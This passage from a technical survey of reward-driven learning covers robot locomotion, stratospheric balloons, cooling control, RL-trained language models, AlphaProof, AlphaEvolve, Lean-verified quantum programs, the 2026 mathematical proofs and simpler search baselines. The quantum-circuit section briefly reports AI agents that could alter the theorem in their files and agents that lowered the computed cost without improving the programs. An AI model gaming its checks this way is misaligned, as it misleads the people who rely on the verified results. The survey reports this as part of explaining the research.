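SSR also shows how much work can go into a reward. A robot that steps on the edge of a stair may slip, but a penalty at the moment of contact comes too late to show clearly which part of the leg's swing was wrong. During training, a separate network therefore predicts where the moving foot will land. The program compares the ground there with the shape of the sole and calculates the unsupported fraction ρ, so if a fifth of the foot would hang over an edge, ρ = 0.2. The reward is

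r = exp(−(ρ_left + ρ_right)² / σ)

which is highest when both feet have full support. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. The policy receives this reward throughout the swing, while it can still move the foot to a better place. In simulation, the robot succeeded almost every time on stairs that left only 3 centimetres of margin for its 22-centimetre foot. Removing the foothold reward, or the prediction of where the foot would land, caused the largest drops in performance.

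#### Humanoids on real ground

Several 2026 studies report how humanoids performed outside the simulator without further training. The robot in *SOLO* (2026) walked a continuous 1.5-kilometre outdoor route over stairs, slopes, grass and uneven ground, using one depth camera. It also climbed more than 100 stairs without interruption. *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026) combines a learned model with an actor–critic policy. Its robot, a Unitree G1, completed 37 of 40 trials on stepping stones, stairs, gaps and balance beams, but the researchers did not test it on rough outdoor terrain.

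In *RPL* (2026), another Unitree G1 had a lower success rate, completing a 50-metre course of slopes, stairs and stepping stones in six of ten attempts. It did equally well with and without a 2-kilogram load. The course was a stricter test because a single misstep ended the attempt. A robot that passes each obstacle 92.5% of the time, the rate in the 40-trial study, would pass six in a row only about 63% of the time (0.925⁶). These robots can evidently cross difficult ground, but even with a success rate above 90% on separate obstacles, they would fall often on a long route with many of them.

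### Balloons and cooling plants

Reward-trained controllers have worked on drones and walking robots, which must react within milliseconds. They have also worked on systems where a decision may take hours to show its effect and engineers cannot run the real system thousands of times.

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used stratospheric balloons to provide internet access. The balloons had no engines and could only move up or down to find a wind blowing in a useful direction, using limited solar power. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to keep a balloon within 50 kilometres of a ground station. Every three minutes, the policy chose whether the balloon should go up, go down or stay at the same height.

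The reward was 1 when the balloon was within 50 kilometres of its target. Beyond that it dropped to 0.4 and halved with every further 100 kilometres, so a balloon 150 kilometres away still earned 0.2 and could earn more by moving closer. The reward also included a small penalty for using power.

The simulator used reconstructions of past winds, which are smoother than real winds and contain errors. The researchers added random variations to these reconstructions, which produced many plausible versions of each historical day and stopped the policy from relying on details of the record. The policy also received an estimate of how uncertain the wind was at each height, so it could learn when to rely less on the forecast.

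In a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific Ocean, balloons flown by the learned policy spent 79% of their time within range, compared with 72% for Loon's previous algorithm. Loon's engineers had refined that algorithm for the company's own fleet, so it was a strong baseline. Alphabet closed Loon in January 2021 because the business was not commercially viable. The researchers later released a public simulator based on the problem.

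Buildings often lack even a good simulator, because every cooling plant has different equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes a controller that learned from each site's own operating data. DeepMind and Google did the work with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment. The controller chose settings such as water temperatures and which chillers to run, to reduce energy use.

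The learned controller used an ensemble of networks to predict how much energy the plant would use at each possible setting and whether it would stay within its operating limits. It then chose the setting with the lowest predicted energy use among those that appeared safe. The existing controller had rarely deviated from its rules, so its records contained little information about alternatives. The learned controller therefore had to try some of them on the working plant, within limits the operators had set.

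The researchers alternated control between the system and the existing rules at two sites. This helped separate the system's effect from that of the weather, which strongly affects cooling costs. The system reduced energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Two sites are too few to predict savings elsewhere, and each installation needed its own data and limits. The trials did not lead to a single controller that any building could use. Former DeepMind and Trane employees had already founded Phaidra to sell learned control of industrial cooling.

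### Why handling objects has been harder

Robots that walk well may still struggle to plug in a cable, partly because contact is hard to simulate. The force between two objects changes abruptly when they touch, and an error of a millimetre can make a plug jam. Cloth, liquids and soft packaging are even harder to simulate. A walking robot can compensate for errors in the simulated friction by adjusting its step, but similar errors may cause a robot hand to drop an object.

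A drone policy controls one machine, and its designers can measure or randomise a few dozen parameters, but a household robot will meet thousands of objects with different shapes, weights and surfaces. It may also have to complete several stages in order. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) points out that an action that looks reasonable now can make a later stage impossible.

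Calculating the reward is another obstacle. A computer can measure a drone's progress at every step by the change in its distance from a gate, but nobody has an equally simple formula for how well a robot has folded a shirt. In simulation, the program at least has access to the position of every piece of cloth, but on a real robot, a person or another network has to judge the result from camera images.

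Training on a real robot avoids simulator errors, but it is slow and can be expensive. Varun Kompella told Sony AI (2025) that the first time he trained a robot outside simulation, it hit the table and snapped a tendon, and the repairs took four months.

#### Starting from imitation

Researchers often begin with human demonstrations, which give the robot a policy that succeeds some of the time. Reinforcement learning can then build on those successes with far less random exploration. The robot can also learn from its own mistakes, which rarely appear in demonstrations, and find faster movements than the ones it copied.

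*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trained real robot arms to do tasks such as inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt. The researchers first recorded a few demonstrations and trained a network to supply the reward by recognising success in camera images. While the robot practised, a person could take over whenever it got into difficulty, and these corrections became part of its training data.

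After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice per task, the robots succeeded almost every time. On average, they succeeded twice as often as policies trained only to imitate people, and finished the tasks 1.8 times as fast. But each policy covered a single task in a fixed workspace, and a person had to supervise the practice.

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, applied a similar idea to a much larger model in *π*\*0.6* (2025). The model first learned many tasks from demonstrations, then practised making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and a value function learned to predict how much longer the robot would need to finish. The policy trained on all the recorded actions, each with a label showing whether it had improved the predicted time. When the robot worked, the program gave the policy the label for improvement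 so that it would choose the better kind of action. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

The gains from practising in a learned video model, such as WorldSync, have been smaller so far. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the most consistent results on real robots. Its policies learned first by imitation, then from recorded data, and then through practice. They succeeded in all 900 test attempts across seven tasks, including folding cloth and pouring. These tests show that the robots were highly reliable at tasks they had practised, which is a much narrower ability than handling whatever a household contains.

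## What changes when a language model proposes the solutions?

Robots often learn from human demonstrations first, because practice is far more useful to a robot that already succeeds some of the time. A large language model gives a similar head start in mathematics and programming. It has learned to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in vast amounts of text and code, so its first attempt at a proof or program is usually plausible and sometimes right.

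A *verifier*, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can score each of the model's attempts without human help. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights so that later attempts are better. They also use them to choose which of the model's many proposals to keep, without changing the model. This filtering is a kind of search, and it would work with any source of proposals, including a person.

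### Training on checked answers

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the language model is the policy. The state is the problem plus the text the model has written so far, and each action adds one token. The reward is 0 until the model finishes its answer. The verifier then gives 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For a problem with a numerical answer, the verifier may only have to compare two numbers.

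An actor–critic method would usually need a critic about as big as the language model, which is expensive. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a cheaper method, the *group-relative* update, which it later used to train its R1 model. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the program compares each attempt with the group's average. The *advantage* of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

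Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so the update reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rare.

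The program then applies the policy-gradient formula given earlier, with the advantage in place of the return. This makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less so. The program often makes several updates from one batch of attempts, so it also limits how far they can go. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. For each token, the program maximises

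min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token in a right attempt earns no further credit once it has become 20% more probable. Without a limit, a few lucky attempts could change the model too much.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model writes a wrong step, corrects it and reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the wrong step too. This tends to average out over many attempts, because wrong steps are more common in the attempts that fail.

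If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves only some of the time.

DeepSeek applied this training directly to a model that had only learned to predict text. The model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%. Researchers disagree about whether such training adds new abilities or makes a model use its existing ones more reliably.

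### AlphaProof

A model can reach the right numerical answer through faulty reasoning, and many theorems have no numerical answer to check. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, avoids both problems. Its *kernel*, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treats Lean as a game, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025).

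The state is the list of statements still to prove, which Lean users call goals. An action is a *tactic*, a short command that turns a goal into simpler ones. For example, if the goal is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n, a tactic could split it into a case where n is even and a case where n is odd. Lean is both the model, which works out the new goals exactly, and the verifier, which confirms that the proof is complete when none remain.

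In AlphaProof, a language model with about 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates the value of each state, and a tree search like AlphaZero's explores where the tactics lead. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs have higher returns. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, the proof needs every part, and AlphaProof uses the value of the hardest one. For example, if a goal splits into an even case that needs three more tactics and an odd case that needs five, the value after the split is −5. The search therefore concentrates on the part most likely to fail.

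Mathematicians had written far too few problems in Lean to train AlphaProof. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026), the developers therefore used a language model to translate about 1 million ordinary problems into Lean, which yielded some 80 million training problems. Many translations were inaccurate but still usable for training, because AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each statement, and Lean can check a proof or disproof of a mistranslated problem too.

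For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained further before giving an answer. A language model wrote many variants of the target problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trained on these while it kept trying the original. A system that always fails on the original gets no successful proofs to learn from, but it may prove some of the easier variants and use what it learns to prove harder ones.

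At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Their conditions were easier in some ways than the contestants'. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

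Later systems did better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several, including Aristotle, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a competition for North American university students. Numina-Lean-Agent used a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.5, with a set of tools for working in Lean. By then, developers no longer had to train a specialised model to prove competition problems, although the general-purpose models had also received some reward training.

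### TTT-Discover

AlphaProof learned from millions of problems before it specialised. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, which starts with an openly available language model and trains it only on the problem to be solved. The model writes a batch of programs, a verifier scores them, and training updates the weights before the next batch. New attempts can also start from good earlier solutions. The aim is one record-setting solution, so it doesn't matter if the trained model is useless for anything else.

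Like AlphaTensor's search, TTT-Discover therefore favours the best outcomes over the average. It maximises

(1/β) · log(average of exp(β · R))

where R is the score. The exponential makes the best scores dominate, and a larger β strengthens the effect. Suppose one policy always scores 5, while another scores 10 one time in ten and 4 otherwise. The second has a lower average, 4.6. With β = 1, however, its objective is about 7.7, compared with 5 for the first, so training favours the policy that sometimes reaches 10.

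TTT-Discover wrote code for graphics processors that ran up to twice as fast as the best previous entries in a programming competition. It also improved the record for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that no difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs too often. The best known bound fell by about 0.01%, from 0.380924 to 0.380876, and even this small gain is certain because the verifier can compute the bound exactly. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars of computing.

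### AlphaEvolve

The previous Erdős record belonged to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses scores only as a filter. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a loop that repeats many times:

1. A database stores earlier programs with their scores.
2. A *prompt sampler* selects some of these programs and puts them into a prompt for the language models.
3. Two versions of Google's Gemini model propose changes to the code. The faster one supplies many ideas, and the stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
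4. An evaluator runs each new program and scores it, and the program goes into the database.

The loop does not change Gemini's weights. Progress accumulates in the database, which supplies later prompts with better programs to build on. One of AlphaEvolve's discoveries took 15 successive changes to the code. If each change had a 1% chance of being right, getting all 15 right at once would take 10³⁰ tries on average. With selection after every change, it would take about 1,500. The second figure assumes that the evaluator gives a higher score after each correct change. If the score rose only after the fifteenth, the database would not help.

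AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job even if half its processors are idle, so a better rule leaves less capacity unused. A simulator based on records of past workloads scored the candidate rules. The chosen rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources and had been in use for more than a year when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve. According to the AlphaEvolve white paper, the developers preferred this rule to one trained by deep reinforcement learning, partly because engineers can read and debug a short piece of code.

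AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for multiplying matrices. The new circuit had to pass checks that it still gave the right results, and Google included it in the design of an upcoming AI chip. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up a calculation used in training Gemini. The calculation ran 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

The developers also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. One improvement was an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions without overlapping. Separately, AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that Google regularly used the system to design its AI chips.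 The system also found better rules for managing a cache in two days, a job that had taken people months. Neither announcement compares AlphaEvolve with a simpler search on these tasks.

### Quantum circuits with proofs

AlphaEvolve needs an evaluator that can run the proposed program. Large quantum programs have no such evaluator, because today's quantum computers are too small to run them and ordinary computers cannot simulate them. In November 2026, researchers at Google instead had AI agents prove that their programs were correct (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*).

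A quantum computer stores information in *qubits* and changes it with operations called gates. One kind, the T gate, requires especially many resources on a computer that corrects its own errors. The researchers therefore scored each program by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of T gates, with lower scores being better. A program with 100 qubits and 3,698 T gates scores about 370,000.

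The researchers wrote each task as a Lean file with blanks for the program, its cost, and proofs of its correctness and cost. A program is correct if, whenever it starts in a state with property P, it ends in a state with property Q. The proof works backwards from Q. In an ordinary program, for instance, x equals 5 after the step "add 2 to x" only if it equalled 3 before. Repeating this for every step shows what must be true at the start.

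Teams of agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon then searched for more efficient programs. They shared verified solutions, partial results and failed approaches on a wiki, and exchanged unproven ideas in scheduled online conferences. An agent could have made its task easier by altering the theorem in its own files, so a separate verifier compared every submission with the original specification.

| Task | Best earlier cost | Cost of the agents' program | Reduction |
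|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the function arcsin | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290-fold |
| Simulate how fusion fuel slows a fast particle | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8-fold |
| Simulate a light-driven reaction | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2-fold |
| Find the energies of an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5-fold |

The arcsin result is the largest improvement, but formal proof contributed least to it. Ordinary computers can simulate a restricted class of arcsin programs in seconds, and by testing programs this way the agents had already reduced the resources needed about 260-fold. Formal proof in Lean let them drop the restriction, which saved another 11%. The improvement was also measured against a method from 2018.

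The fusion result is more impressive because nobody could have tested a program of that size. The simulation advances in many small steps, and the number of steps depends on the strongest interaction the program has to allow for. The agents' program moves the electrons onto a spatial grid. Physics allows at most two electrons at any grid point, so the program can ignore the much stronger interactions that would occur if more could share a point. It needs 12.8 times fewer steps, although each step uses 1.42 times as many T gates. It also needs 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650. Together, these changes account for nearly all of the 11.8-fold reduction.

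Shirobokov and colleagues found that, on average across the three scientific tasks, 61% of the cost reduction came from ideas within a single team, 24% from the conferences and 15% from material that other teams had shared. People chose the problems, wrote the specifications and interpreted the results. They also had to correct some specifications when agents found ways to lower the calculated cost without improving the program. Even the improved simulations are far too large for the first error-corrected quantum computers.

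### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Language models and Lean also produced several of the most important mathematical results in decades. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a month later it released several hundred other results at once (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

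#### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used its quantum version for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In autumn 2026, OpenAI submitted an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that it is to a committee of outside experts. The result is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, about the minimum energy of the theory's particles, was still open in late November.

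A committee of five physicists and mathematicians reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, keeping the proof materials private during the review. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they explain that a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but people must judge whether it proves the announced theorem. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof relies.

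#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set. If it is true, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and also covers a more general form of the hypothesis.

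The next day, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined carefully. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a further check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

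*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge decided to combine two ideas that worked in a much simpler setting, and he identified where in number theory they might apply. One obstacle was that a known proof of a related theorem relies on functions that reach zero many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude suggested imitating this with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, with about √X links for a sum over numbers up to X. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

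OpenAI's October results needed much less guidance. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Mathematicians accept the Riemann proof but do not yet understand it. Alpöge released only the Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI models, but it still takes the proof's central inequality from the Lean code instead of proving it.

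#### Exotic four-dimensional spheres

Two spaces can match continuously, meaning that one can be stretched into the other, but fail to match smoothly because every such stretching creates a crease somewhere. According to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, this never happens with the four-dimensional sphere. In six papers dated December 4, 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. The Lean proof covers one such sphere, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also contain an argument that there are infinitely many (GeekRadar, 2026, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*).

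### What developers disclose about reward training

The AlphaProof and TTT-Discover papers describe their rewards, training methods and results in detail. Much less is public about the general-purpose models behind the newest results. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it said that the model had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning and that its performance kept improving with more of this training. The company did not publish the training problems, the rewards or the algorithm.

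The main text of the quantum-circuit paper describes the agents, the verifier and the specifications, but not how Google trained Gemini 4 Carbon. The passages that Mowshowitz quotes from Alpöge are about who had which idea, not how Anthropic trained Claude. Douglas and colleagues discuss whether the Yang–Mills proof is valid and who should get credit for it, but not how the model that produced it was trained.

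Lean acted as a filter in all these projects, since the researchers kept only what it accepted. It may also have supplied rewards when the companies trained the models, but these accounts don't show whether it did. If the companies trained the models on large numbers of Lean-checked proofs, the Riemann and Yang–Mills results are partly successes of the method behind AlphaProof.

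## How much of the success is due to reward-driven learning?

Earlier systems are easier to judge than the ones behind the Riemann and Yang–Mills proofs, because other researchers have tried simpler methods on the problems those earlier systems worked on. The most thorough comparison has been on matrix multiplication.

### Matrix multiplication by random walk

Three days after the AlphaTensor paper came out in 2022, two mathematicians in Austria, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, improved one of its records with a conventional search program, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) explains the method. The program starts with a complete, correct scheme and keeps rewriting it, whereas AlphaTensor builds each scheme from nothing, one multiplication at a time.

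The main rewriting step, a *flip*, applies to any two multiplications that share a factor. The school method for 2×2 matrices includes these two:

- a₁b₁, which the method adds to c₁
- a₁b₂, which it adds to c₂

Both contain a₁, so a flip can replace them with

- a₁(b₁ + b₂), added to c₁
- a₁b₂, added to c₂ and subtracted from c₁

The answer c₁ now receives a₁(b₁ + b₂) − a₁b₂, which equals a₁b₁ as before. The scheme is still correct and still has eight multiplications, but the new factor b₁ + b₂ may match a factor somewhere else, which would make new flips possible.

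Occasionally the walk reaches a scheme with an unnecessary multiplication. Suppose a scheme computes xy, xz and x(y + z). The third product is the sum of the other two, so the program can delete it and use xy + xz instead, a step called a *reduction*.

The *flip graph* is the network of all correct schemes, linked by these steps. The program walks through it at random, without a neural network or any training. For 2×2 matrices modulo 2, Strassen's method is only eight steps from the school method. Reductions are much rarer for 3×3 matrices. Kauers and Moosbauer found none among the nearly 600,000 schemes four steps from the school method. But their program could take 100 million steps within minutes. More than 95% of walks of up to 10 million steps got down to 23 multiplications, the record since 1976.

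They searched modulo 2, where there are fewer possible factors and so more matches. To convert a scheme to ordinary arithmetic, they tried to extend it to work modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on. They found more than 100,000 4×4 schemes with 47 multiplications, but could not extend any of them even to modulo 4. They did convert a 5×5 scheme with 97 multiplications, which beat the previous record of 98 in ordinary arithmetic.

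### The records since AlphaTensor

The table shows the number of multiplications in the best known schemes.

| Problem | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor (2022) | Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) | Best by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 5×5, modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 93 |
| 4×4, ordinary arithmetic | 49 | 49 | 49 | 48 |

AlphaTensor's results helped Kauers and Moosbauer's random-walk search in two ways. For 5×5 matrices modulo 2, the random walk got no lower than 97 multiplications when it started from the schoolbook method, but it reached 95 within seconds when it started from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication scheme. For 4×4 matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer had not searched because they thought 49 multiplications could not be beaten. After they learned that AlphaTensor had found a scheme with 47, they ran their program from scratch, and after a week it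 found an unrelated scheme with 47. Kauers told Quanta Magazine that they could have done it earlier if somebody had told them there was something to find.

Later researchers improved the walk, for example by adding a *plus* step, which splits one multiplication into two. This makes the scheme temporarily worse but lets the program escape from dead ends. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F2* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) proves that flips and plus steps together can turn any scheme modulo 2 into any other. The paper's program takes about a billion steps a second on one graphics processor. Starting from the school method, it found a 4×4 scheme with 47 multiplications in all ten test runs, in 40 seconds on average. The paper also reduces the record for 7×7 matrices modulo 2 from 248 multiplications to 245. The records for 5×5, 6×6 and 7×7 matrices modulo 2 now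 all come from flip-graph searches.

In five-minute runs on 5×5 matrices, the fast program averaged about 108 multiplications, well above the record of 93. The search that set the record was limited to schemes with certain symmetries, which made the search space much smaller. Here, a mathematician's choice of where to search helped more than extra search steps.

Researchers have also applied flip graphs to rectangular matrices. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (Perminov, 2026) improved the records for 79 sizes with an open-source program that runs on machines from a 12-core laptop to a 96-core server. Three months later, *Meta Flip Graph Meets Serendipitous Product* (Perminov, 2026) improved results for 207 of the 680 sizes studied by combining the flip-graph walk with a better way to build large schemes from small ones.

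#### The 48-multiplication schemes

In 2025, AlphaEvolve improved 4×4 matrix multiplication in ordinary arithmetic by finding a scheme with 48 multiplications that uses complex numbers. Applying the scheme repeatedly to blocks reduces the work for large matrices from about N^2.81 to N^2.79. Dumas and Pernet then changed the coordinates so that the scheme needs only fractions (*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, 2025).

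AlphaEvolve's claim to be first is open to question. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, cite a complex scheme with 48 multiplications that Kaporin published in 2024. They proved that no change of coordinates can remove the complex numbers from Kaporin's scheme, so AlphaEvolve's was more useful. They also proved that AlphaEvolve's scheme has no equivalent with whole-number coefficients. Such a scheme would take less computation. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a scheme with 47 multiplications as an open problem.

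#### What no search of small schemes could find

Neither AlphaTensor nor the flip-graph searches found a way to multiply 3×3 matrices with fewer than 23 multiplications. *The rank of 3×3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no method with 22 multiplications exists, either modulo 2 or with whole-number coefficients. If fractions are allowed, the minimum could still be anywhere from 19 to 23.

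The biggest advance for very large matrices was OpenAI's proof, in autumn 2026, that the number of operations needed to multiply two N×N matrices grows no faster than about N^2.25. The previous best exponent was about 2.371. A 4×4 scheme would need 22 multiplications or fewer to match the new exponent (4^2.25 is about 22.6), so reducing the count from 48 to 47 would barely help.

Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) give a simplified version of the argument in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*. They start with the task of multiplying two polynomials with *a* coefficients each, which is known to take essentially 2*a* − 1 multiplications. They define a measure of how much matrix multiplication can be extracted from this task, and show that it is at least *a*^(4/3) and at most (2*a* − 1)^(3/ω), where ω is the exponent for matrix multiplication. Both bounds can hold for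 very large *a* only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, so ω is at most 9/4. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI followed this on November 24 with a partly machine-checked proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

### Rivals to AlphaDev

AlphaDev's developers found that making random changes to a good human program produced routines as short as AlphaDev's for sorting three, four or five numbers. Soon after the paper appeared, the machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos showed that GPT-4 could also spot the unnecessary instruction AlphaDev had removed from the three-number routine, when prompted to look for one.

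*Enumerative synthesis* is a more systematic alternative that tries programs in order of length and discards duplicates. There are only six ways to order three numbers, so a computer can run each unfinished program on all six. If two unfinished programs always leave the same values in memory, the search needs to keep only one. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2025) used this kind of search to generate sorting routines for three and four numbers within seconds, without any learning.

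Neither result covers the routines that take a varying number of inputs. For those routines, length predicts speed poorly, and AlphaDev still clearly outperformed random changes.

### The dispute over chip placement

A computer chip contains large blocks of memory, called *macros*, and millions of much smaller components. Engineers have to arrange them so that the wires are short and not too crowded. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained a policy at Google to place the macros one at a time. A conventional method then placed the small components, and the policy received the reward

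R = −wirelength − λ·congestion − γ·density

where λ and γ set the importance of the last two terms. These are quick estimates, since a full evaluation of a layout takes many hours. The researchers reported that the policy produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts.

The obvious alternative is *simulated annealing*, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout. It keeps every improvement and sometimes keeps a change that makes the layout worse, but does so less often as the search goes on. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt the parts of Google's method that were missing from its public code and tested it on openly available chip designs. Annealing usually scored better than Google's method on Google's own reward, and a commercial tool usually produced shorter wiring. They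 also found that Google's code used starting positions from another commercial tool. Without that information, the final wires were 7–10% longer.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that this was not a test of their method. They said the critics had skipped *pre-training*, in which the original policy was first trained on 20 other chip blocks. They said the critics had also used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested on older kinds of chip. The critics' group later published an updated assessment that included Google's newer release and a stronger version of annealing, and did not reverse their conclusion.

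The reply is right that a method designed to learn from earlier chips should be tested after it has done so. But those who propose a complicated method should show that it beats a well-tuned simple one, and outsiders cannot repeat the original comparison because Google's chip designs are confidential. *Nature* investigated the paper and let it stand, with an addendum in 2024. Google says it has used the method in several generations of its AI chips, with wires up to 6.2% shorter than in its experts' layouts. That is good evidence that the method is useful, but it doesn't show that annealing would have done worse given the same computing time on the same blocks.

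### Does reward training give language models new abilities?

The simplest alternative to training a language model with rewards is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. Researchers measure the result with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

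Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and often solved more. Most of the trained models' reasoning was already fairly probable under the original models. The researchers concluded that training mainly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, while making some rarer solutions less likely.

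Other researchers have answered in three ways:

- **The measure may flatter the original model.** With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained model stayed ahead on some mathematics tests however many attempts they allowed.
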